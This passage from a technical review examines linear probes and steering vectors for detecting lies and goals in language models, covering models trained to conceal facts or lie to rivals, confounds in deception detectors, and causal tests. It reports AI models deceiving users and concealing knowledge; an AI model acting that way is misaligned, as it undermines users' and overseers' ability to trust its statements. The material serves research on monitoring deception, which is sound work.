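The scores in the last column are biased upward because the best prompts were chosen after the test results were known. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the classes, but a probe trained this way can use any difference between the classes, including one unrelated to deception.

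Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes also work on models trained to lie. They first confirmed that the method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues works on prompted lies in a wide range of models, where its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.84. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman and chooses French grammatical endings to match, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. As controls, Cooney and colleagues asked questions of the same form about information the model really doesn't have, such as the user's age.

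On these models, the probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and its balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52. An AUROC of 0.75 means the probe still ranks many lies above honest replies, so a balanced accuracy near chance suggests a badly placed cut-off. If all scores shift by the same amount on the new conversations, their ranking stays the same, but a cut-off set on Alpaca replies is no longer in the right place. Training wasn't the only cause of the decline, because the AUROC was also only 0.68 when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the same denial.

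Lies that come from training are not always so hard to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which encode facts about politically sensitive subjects but learned in training to conceal them. Probes on the models' activations detected the lies about as well as a language model that read and classified the replies, and used less compute.

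When most lies in a test set are prompted, a high overall score can also hide a detector's failure on unprompted lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. But in the smaller model's test data, only 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies came without an instruction to deceive. The AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72 on such unprompted lies and between 0.90 and 1.00 on prompted ones.

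### Rebuilding the filter for new noise

Part of the decline could come from the filter. A probe trained on one-sentence facts learns to cancel the variation among those facts, but a deployed model also writes code, emails and long explanations, which can vary in other ways. In the mirrored-noise example from the previous section, the filter from dataset A has an AUROC of 0.90 on dataset B, although the signal has the same pattern in both. The plain difference of means reaches 0.98 because it doesn't rely on the noise in dataset A.

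A third option is to rebuild the filter, as Haufe and colleagues suggest for datasets that share a signal but not their noise. It combines the old pattern with the covariance of the new data:

new filter = (new Σₓ)⁻¹ × old pattern

For dataset B this gives

Σₓ⁻¹ = (1/0.40) × [0.15, −0.30; −0.30, 3.27]

new filter = (1/0.40) × (0.15, −0.30), or (1, −2) after rescaling

This filter, which has an AUROC above 0.999, is the one that a probe trained on B's own labels would find, but the calculation used no labels from B. The total covariance can come from unlabelled text because the lies in that text only add a multiple of δδᵀ to the covariance, which changes the new filter's length but not its direction.

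The old pattern has to be accurate, though. Suppose sampling error has turned it slightly, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The result then depends on how many lies the new text contains:

| Filter | Weights | AUROC on dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | (1, 2) | 0.90 |
| Exact old pattern, used as a filter | (1, 0) | 0.982 |
| Rebuilt from the exact pattern | (1, −2) | above 0.999 |
| Rebuilt from the inexact pattern, 50% lies | (1, 0.23) | 0.975 |
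| Rebuilt from the inexact pattern, 1% lies | (1, −1.6) | above 0.999 |

If the pattern is inexact, the calculation treats part of the real signal as noise and suppresses it. This does a lot of damage when lies are common, because the signal then makes up much of the variance, but it barely matters when lies are rare, because the covariance is then almost entirely noise. That is a reason to estimate the covariance from ordinary deployment text, where lies are hopefully rare.

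The main obstacle in a language model is the size of the covariance matrix. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 channels, so its covariance matrix has about 34 million distinct entries. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* warns that errors in this matrix carry over into the probe's direction, even for smaller models, whose matrices have 2.4 to 4.7 million entries. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which stabilises the estimate much as adding λ to its diagonal does.

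Shrinkage can work well when the pattern and the covariance come from the same data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), projecting activations onto the difference of means detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.834. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of a shrunken covariance matrix raised the average to 0.920, close to the 0.928 that logistic regression achieved.

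Nobody appears to have published a test of the full procedure, with an old pattern and a new covariance, on a language model. Ying and colleagues come closest. They use a new task's covariance and difference of means to predict how well an existing probe will do on that task, but they don't change the probe. Marks and Tegmark dropped the covariance correction when they applied their truth probes to other datasets, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Researchers could test the full procedure by computing the difference of means from an existing deception dataset and estimating the covariance from unlabelled replies in a new setting. They could then compare the old filter, the difference of means and the rebuilt filter on held-out labelled replies.

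Rebuilding the filter can't fix every failure. As the previous section explained, new noise alone can't push an AUROC well below 0.5. The AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's known facts therefore suggests that the probe detects something correlated with lying in the training data but with honesty in the test data.

### What the training labels share with lying

The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has an unusually simple pattern. Each statement appears once with each prompt, so the difference of means is the average change in the activation when the researchers swap one prompt for the other and keep the words of the reply the same. The pattern therefore contains everything the prompt changes: perhaps an intention to deceive, but also the idea of a dishonest person, a tone, or an expectation that a false statement is coming.

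When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of layer for 2.7%, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content, but a probe that detected only the wording of an instruction would also depend heavily on the prompts. In a more direct control reported by Jayabahu, probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions when applied to inserted replies that stated no answer and so were not lies.

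A transformation of the weights can't settle which of these things the probe detects. Suppose lying and the instruction to lie both affect an activation:

h = a₁ × lie + a₂ × instruction + ε

If the model lies whenever it receives the instruction and never otherwise, the two labels are identical and the data depend only on the sum a₁ + a₂. Consider two models with independent noise of variance 1 in each of two channels:

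| | Effect of lying | Effect of the instruction | Training AUROC | AUROC on unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.59 |

In both models, the difference of means, the best filter and its pattern all point along (3, 1). The training data from the two models have the same distribution, so any calculation on those data gives the same answer for both, apart from sampling error. Only new examples can show that one probe mainly detects lies and the other mainly detects instructions. The AUROCs for model 2 resemble the split between prompted and unprompted lies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, though that split could have other explanations.

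The theorem from Haufe and colleagues has the same limit. For several signals, it requires the inverse of Σₛ, the covariance matrix of the scores, and this inverse doesn't exist if one score is a copy of another. If the two labels are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a researcher who has recorded both can fit a forward model with two signals and estimate a₁ and a₂ separately, but the estimates are less certain. A correlation of r between the labels multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 5 for r = 0.9 and 50 for r = 0.99. A pattern computed from a single deception probe doesn't separate a₁ from a₂ at any correlation above zero.

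Jayabahu gives an example from a real model in which two variables have identical labels. In a simple game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to exactly 1.

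Jayabahu trained three copies of Gemma-2-9B with rewards, and all three lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the bit. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu points out that it may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. The comparison shows that an inverted score doesn't prove the information is gone, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief about the bit.

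Even two probes of the same type can resolve this ambiguity differently. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and, for each instruction, trained a new probe on the model's conversations with allies. For one instruction, the new probe and a probe trained under a different instruction were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, the new probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.080 and the other probe's was 0.986. Someone who retrained a probe for every version of a model could mistake a difference like this for a change in the model.

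The label "lie" may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. An automated reviewer disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Some of these "lies" may therefore be correct answers to questions with a faulty answer key, and the pattern obtained with these labels would partly describe those questions.

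### Controls that can separate the causes

The most direct remedy is to change one thing while keeping the others fixed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the truthful answers followed the assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both answers followed the character prompt. The researchers also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

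Some of their AUROCs for detecting correct answers in Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same statement, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Same prompt, honest or dishonest reply | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
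| Facts, negated facts and instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on activations from layer 22. The third row shows the benefit and the limit of matched pairs. That probe was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so putting both test answers after one prompt hardly affects it. But the honest replies repeat what the prompt says and the dishonest ones contradict it, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt. It ranks the wrong answer that follows the formatting rule above the correct one almost every time.

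The last row shows the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Part of its training data consists of questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. The researchers supply both the right and the wrong answer and label each by whether it is correct. In these examples, the answer that follows the instruction is false, whereas in ordinary examples it is true. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the data so that the probe would pass that test. The result with the character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

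The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. Someone could object that a model playing a flat-earther has temporarily adopted the belief and is not lying. On that view, a probe that follows the character's beliefs is not wrong. No pattern can resolve this disagreement, because it is about which examples to label as lies.

A second control is to test the same probe against other labels. A researcher can record whether each reply followed its instruction, whether the model was playing a role, and how probable the reply was, and then compute an AUROC for each label. If a "deception" score predicts role-play better than lies, it probably doesn't measure deception. The researcher can also compute a pattern for each label and compare it with the deception pattern. Natarajan and colleagues made a similar comparison using probe scores. Probes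 trained on prompts about harmless behaviour, such as joking or role-play, formed a separate group from the deception probes. But the scores of six deception probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so these were in effect nearly the same probe.

Testing a probe on a kind of deception absent from its training data guards against causes that nobody thought to label. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a suitable benchmark, Liars' Bench, which sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief they contradict. Cooney and colleagues report that probes performed close to chance in many of its settings. Natarajan and colleagues generated test data for each of their 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of them. About three would be expected by chance, so the probes are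 somewhat specific but far from reliably so.

Passing all the known controls does not guarantee that a probe works. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect in the three tests that von Klinski and colleagues built to find confounding causes, but its AUROC was 0.171 with the shared character prompt. They conclude that other confounding causes probably remain.

Counting directions doesn't replace these tests, because a high count may reflect correlated noise rather than many separate representations of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. Each step removes a filter, which can leave much of the signal behind. In the Gaussian example, this procedure would find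 two directions for a signal that has only one pattern.

### Which vector suits which task

An operator who wants to catch deceptive replies needs a filter. Replacing the filter with its pattern can make detection worse, as it did in the hallucination data, where performance fell from 0.928 to 0.834. The pattern is worth considering as a detector mainly when the noise has changed and the operator has too little data to rebuild the filter. In either case, the operator should choose between them by testing both on replies like those the model will produce in use.

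To say what the probe has detected, we need the pattern, computed on examples in which the possible causes vary separately. For example, an auditor might claim that a model represents its own statement as false. A pattern that stays the same when the instruction, the role and the wording are held fixed would be much better evidence for this than large weights or a pattern from prompted lies, although it wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Large weights don't support the claim, because they may belong to channels that cancel tone or topic. A pattern from prompted lies doesn't support it either, because it includes the effect of the prompt.

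There is a good case for not interpreting a working detector's weights at all. An operator can judge a deception probe by its results, as the designer of a brain-computer interface does, and measure how many lies it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A probe can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying, provided an auditor combines it with other evidence. A confounding cause then does no harm as long as it continues to occur with the behaviour the operator wants to catch.

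This argument depends on having realistic tests. Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model that lies strategically to protect a bad goal. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, which they consider well out of reach for current methods. Accuracy on prompted lies alone can't justify such a claim, because an operator would also need to know what the probe detects and whether it will detect the same thing in an untested model.

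## Goals and steering: information that is present and information that is used

A model that summarises a crime novel has to keep track of the thief's goal. A probe may be able to read that goal from the model's activations, even though it isn't the model's own goal. An auditor who finds a goal with a probe therefore still has to determine whether that goal influences the model's behaviour.

### Encoded, decodable and used

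A goal is encoded in a model's activations if different goals produce different distributions of activations. It is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict the goal from new activations better than chance. It is used if changing only the part of the activations that carries the goal changes the model's behaviour.

An unrestricted probe with unlimited data could decode everything that is encoded. A linear probe can miss encoded information, as in the "exclusive or" example. A model can use only information that is encoded, but that information doesn't have to be linearly decodable, because later layers can compute nonlinear functions of it.

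Some formal definitions also separate reading a concept from changing it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with two definitions of the "linear representation hypothesis" (the idea that models represent concepts as directions), one connected to probing and the other to steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends both definitions to models that control robots. In this version the steering vector can differ between situations, whereas most work on language models looks for a single fixed vector.

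### Causal conclusions from encoding and decoding models

Neuroscientists can rarely change one pattern of brain activity without changing others. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) therefore sets out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports without such interventions. In the paper, a channel is relevant to an encoding model if it varies with the experimental condition (the marginal question from earlier), and to a decoding model if it helps to predict the condition when all the other channels are known (the conditional question).

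The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. It comes before in a stimulus-based experiment, where the experimenters can randomise the condition. In a response-based experiment, the condition, such as which hand a volunteer moves, follows the brain activity.

| Experiment | Model | If a channel is relevant | If a channel is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
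| Stimulus-based | Encoding | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect |
| Stimulus-based | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Response-based | Encoding | No conclusion | It is not a cause of the response |
| Response-based | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |

An example for each row shows why:

- Experimenters play one of two sounds at random, and a channel differs between them. The sound must have caused the difference, because randomisation rules out a common cause.
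- In the heartbeat example, a decoder of the stimulus needs channel 2, which the stimulus doesn't affect.
- Channel 1 causes a movement and also drives channel 2. Both channels vary with the movement, but changing channel 2 would not change the movement.
- An unrecorded process causes both a movement and activity in channel 1, and channel 2 adds noise to channel 1. A decoder of the movement needs both channels, but neither causes the movement.

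Researchers can learn more by combining the two models. If a stimulus affects a channel that the decoder doesn't need, the effect must have passed through other recorded channels. If the decoder needs a channel that the stimulus doesn't affect, that channel acts as a suppressor, or in Weichwald and colleagues' terms, provides "brain state context".

They applied these rules to EEG recordings from 17 volunteers instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. All six components of brain activity varied with the instruction, but the decoder needed only two, one from sensorimotor areas and one from visual areas. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly. This conclusion depends on negative results from decoders that were right on only 53% to 84% of trials, and they acknowledge that more data could overturn such results.

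For a language model, the source of the label determines which rows apply. If the prompt sets the label, as with honest and dishonest instructions, the experiment is stimulus-based, and a difference between the class means shows an effect of the prompt. If the label comes from what the model does next, the experiment is response-based. An activation pattern is a linear encoding model, so in this case a nonzero entry shows only that a channel might be a cause of the behavior. Unlike most neuroscientists, researchers who study language models can test this by changing the activation and observing whether the behavior changes.

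### What researchers have probed as goals and intentions

Recent studies of goals and intentions use labels that refer to quite different things. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, some labels are the model's upcoming moves. A two-layer nonlinear probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy from activations recorded after the model had written its reasoning. Activations from before the reasoning worked better for longer plans, but even with these, accuracy was only 7% for the first five moves. A four-layer probe was not consistently better, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the navigation task itself. But we can't tell from a model's next few moves why it is heading for the target.

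*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) probed for the user's goal. In each message, the user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message end with the same sentences, and only the opening reveals what the user wants. In a small Qwen model, a probe trained on seven phrasings of each wish classified the eighth with 100% accuracy, compared with 48% for a classifier that used only word counts. The model encoded what the user wanted but did not reliably act on it, giving unwanted feedback on 35% of the messages that asked for recognition.

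*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe on an agent's reasoning predicted how strongly the agent favoured some actions over others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. In Natarajan and colleagues' work on deception, the "intent" came from the system prompt.

None of these labels identifies a goal that a model pursues across many tasks, which is what an auditor looking for a dangerous goal would need. To train a probe for such a goal, researchers would first need models they know have it.

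### Which of two instructions wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, which is closer to a choice between goals. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in English or in Spanish, and a program for each pair that checks which one the reply follows. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the developer's system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, the share of replies that followed the developer's instruction ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model. Llama was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message.

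They recorded Llama's activation at the last token of the prompt and trained probes to predict which instruction would win. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for what they call "IID mass-mean". Despite its name, this last direction is the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which is a filter rather than a plain difference of means. They added only 0.000001 to the diagonal of Σ, so the filter is probably close to unpenalised. The absolute value of its cosine with the difference of means averaged only 0.02 across layers.

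A classifier given only which pair was in conflict, which instruction came from the developer and how each was worded reached 0.80. Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat the probe's 17-point advantage over this baseline as evidence of an internal signal about the outcome. Some of that advantage may arise because the baseline adds up separate contributions from each fact, so it can't learn that the plain-text instruction beats the JSON one regardless of which came from the developer. A probe on activations can learn this if the activations encode the combination. For Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 on other categories, compared with 0.68 on their own. Differences in noise between categories could explain some of this poor transfer, but the result gives little support to the idea of one general signal for which instruction wins.

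For the steering experiment, they chose four pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They added vectors to Llama's activations at layer 12 and measured how many coherent replies followed the developer:

| Vector added | Replies that followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Logistic regression weights for one pair, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
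| Average of the four weight vectors, strength 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four weight vectors, strength 7 | 53% |
| "IID mass-mean" direction | 16% at best |

They had to exclude incoherent replies because the checking programs could make mistakes. In one setting, 98% of the replies were repetitive loops, yet the programs counted 28% of all replies as following the developer. In another, steering made Llama write in the future tense, which the program counted as the present tense.

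This experiment shows that the filter with the best separation can steer badly. It doesn't show that filters steer better than patterns, because all the vectors in the table are filters, including the "mass-mean" direction that did worse. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used the plain difference of means as a probe but not as a steering vector.

The average may have worked because it was closer to a pattern. In the earlier example of two datasets with mirrored noise, the filters (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), the pattern the datasets share. Averaging four probes could similarly keep a common signal while cancelling the weights that deal with each pair's own noise. However, a single probe trained on all the pairs together pointed in a similar direction to the average but steered less effectively, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Computing the cosine of each vector with the difference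 of means at layer 12 would test the explanation directly.

### Later layers have filters of their own

Neurons and attention heads in later layers also take weighted sums of the activation, so each has its own filters. If one of these filters is r, adding a vector v to the activation changes the filter's output by r·v, ignoring any rescaling in between. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on r, which a probe doesn't measure.

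In the Gaussian example, the best filter is (1, 2) and the pattern is (1, 0). Adding (3, 0), a multiple of the pattern, raises the probe's score by 3, which is the distance between the class averages. So does adding (0.6, 1.2), a multiple of the filter. Their effects on later layers can be very different:

| Filter r in a later layer | Effect of adding (3, 0) | Effect of adding (0.6, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
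| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| (2, −1) | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.2 |

The last row shows why a pattern doesn't prove that the model uses a signal. The signal is expressed in channel 1, and a probe can decode it almost perfectly, but a model whose later layers read only channel 2 would behave the same if someone removed the signal.

A zero in the pattern doesn't prove that a channel is unused, either. In the first row, the later layer gives channel 2 a weight of 2 to cancel noise, so changing that channel changes the output. Yet channel 2 is statistically independent of the output in the original data, so the rule for response-based encoding would wrongly exclude it as a cause. The rule assumes that independence never results from two influences cancelling exactly. Weichwald and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely unless something in nature favours it. Training may favour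 it in a network, because a layer has to cancel the noise to read a signal accurately.

The same example shows why it is hard to compare steering vectors fairly. When the later layer has the same filter as the probe, adding either (3, 0) or (0.6, 1.2) raises its output by 3. The/second vector, which lies along the filter, is less than half as long, so it would have the larger effect at equal length. But adding (3, 0) moves the centre of the negative class exactly onto the centre of the positive class, while adding (0.6, 1.2) moves it to (−0.9, 1.2). Channel 2 has a standard deviation of 0.39, so a value of 1.2 is about three standard deviations from its average in either class. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such an unusual activation.

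Suppose a later layer applies the filter w = Σ⁻¹δ. Among vectors v of equal ordinary length |v|, the one that changes the layer's output most points along w. If length is instead measured relative to the noise, as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the most effective vector points along the pattern, Σw = δ. Matching vectors by how much they disturb predictions on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker do, is therefore fairer than matching them by ordinary length.

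### Do patterns steer better than filters?

The largest improvement from steering with class averages comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas, who had found that their probes' weights and patterns pointed in very different directions. For each question, they averaged the "recovering" activations (c₊), which had led the answer-only prompt to the right answer, and the "failed" ones (c₋). They then rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt until it pointed along c₊ − 0.5c₋, without changing its length:

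| Direction of the activation | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| c₊ − 0.5c₋ for the question | 85% | 86% |
| c₊ for the question | 80% | 82% |
| c₋ for the question | 9% | 16% |
| Average of the questions' directions for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated activations even beat written reasoning, which reached 69% and 77%, and the models wrote about a tenth as many tokens.

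This is strong evidence that the activation at that position affects the answer, but weaker evidence on whether patterns steer better than filters. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the right answer to each question to sort its activations, so the method partly reuses activations that they already knew would work. Their direction, c₊ − 0.5c₋, also gives c₋ half the weight of c₊, whereas a difference of means would weight them equally. In Llama, the average cosine between c₊ and c₋ is 0.89. If the two averages have equal length, the direction is about 22 degrees from c₊ and 54 degrees from the difference of means. They don't report steering with the probes' weights, so there is no filter to compare the direction with.

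The task averages didn't help, although the difference between the two classes was stable within each task. This suggests that knowing how useful activations differ from others in general is not enough to solve a particular question. But the full rotation also gives the activation the same direction for every question in a task, which removes information about the individual question. Adding a modest multiple of the task's difference of means would change the activation less.

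Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of vector directly. The difference of means usually had the larger effect on whether a model labelled statements as true, although the vectors differed in length. Kwon reports the opposite for the user's wish for recognition. A difference of means at layer 24 of the small Qwen model did not reduce unwanted feedback, while logistic regression weights at layer 30 raised the share of replies without such feedback from 65% to 98%.

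Kwon changed the layer and the type of vector at the same time, and points out that either could explain the improvement. A separate comparison shows that the layer matters. Steering at layer 24 left the share at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%, even though a probe could decode the user's wish almost perfectly at both layers.

These experiments don't establish that either kind of vector is generally better. A fair test would compute both from the same examples, add them at the same layers and match how much they disturb unrelated text. It should also include filters with several penalty strengths, because a strongly penalised filter may be close to the pattern.

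### Unreliable vectors and random controls

Even a well-estimated difference of means can steer unreliably. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including a preference for immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. In each pair, one answer showed the behaviour and the other didn't. Braun measured how adding the vector changed the model's preference between the two answers on 500 new questions. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and on some questions the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer.

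Too little data is unlikely to be the main reason, because for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. A better predictor was how closely the activation differences for individual pairs aligned with their average. Suppose the behaviour changes half of the activations by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3). The average change is (1, 0), but its cosine with each individual change is only 0.32. More data would make the estimate of (1, 0) more precise, but (1, 0) would still be a poor description of every example.

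Steering also worked better when the two classes were well separated along the difference of means, which is when the pattern is itself a good filter. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a successful vector need not be the only direction, or even the main one, that represents the behaviour.

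Filters can also steer a model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B with the weights of logistic regression probes that distinguish correct answers from common misconceptions. They added the weight vector to the model's activations while it answered 617 new questions. The error rate was 61% at the most negative strength, 56% without steering and 52% at the most positive strength. Over the same range, a random vector changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and a random vector perpendicular to the weights by 0.3 points. The effect is therefore specific to the weight vector, but at best it prevented only about one error in fourteen.

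Random vectors sometimes do much better than this. Kwon steered 24 messages towards criticism and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies gave feedback in the first case. In the small Qwen model, the difference was 14 replies with the probe's weights and 13 with the best of 48 random vectors. In a larger Qwen model, the differences were 16 and 15. A probe could also decode whether the user wants sympathy or a solution, but some random vectors had a larger effect than its weights.

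*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports an equally negative result. Adding a vector associated with a particular action made the agent choose that action in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random vector of the same length. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the information is unused, because the experiment covered only some layers and directions and included no vector known to work.

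A random vector is a fairly weak control, since most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. A stricter control is a vector for an unrelated property that the model represents about as strongly. It also helps to check what else the steering changes. When Kwon steered the small Qwen model towards recognition, the share of replies that gave feedback to users who had asked for criticism fell from 77% to 7%, so the steering didn't make the model better at following users' wishes.

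### Removing the information

Adding a vector shows that changing the activation can affect behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on the information. Researchers can test whether it does by removing the information and seeing if the behaviour changes.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared the computations behind a probe's score with those behind the model's next token. They replaced the feed-forward sublayers of Gemma-2-2B with networks of sparse features, then traced which features contributed to each result. For a toxicity probe, removing the features that mattered only for the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's average score at 102.

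This separation is partly built into the method, because the researchers chose features that contributed to one result and not the other. But removing the features that contributed to both lowered the toxicity score by about as much as removing the probe's own features, and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The probe therefore detects some information that affects the next token and some that doesn't. Information that doesn't affect the next token might still affect later ones, which the experiment didn't measure.

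For truthfulness, the two sets of computations were harder to separate. Removing the features that mattered only for the probe changed the next token in 25% of cases, and removing the shared features changed it in 67%.

How researchers measure the effect of a removal also matters. Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction from the activations of five models and found that the AUROC for detecting correct answers fell to about 0.5. They describe the direction as necessary, but the test shows only that it is necessary for detection. To show that a model uses the direction, they would have to erase it while the model answers questions and check whether the model makes more mistakes. The equivalent test for a goal is to remove the goal's pattern while an agent works and check whether the agent stops pursuing the goal but can still do other tasks.
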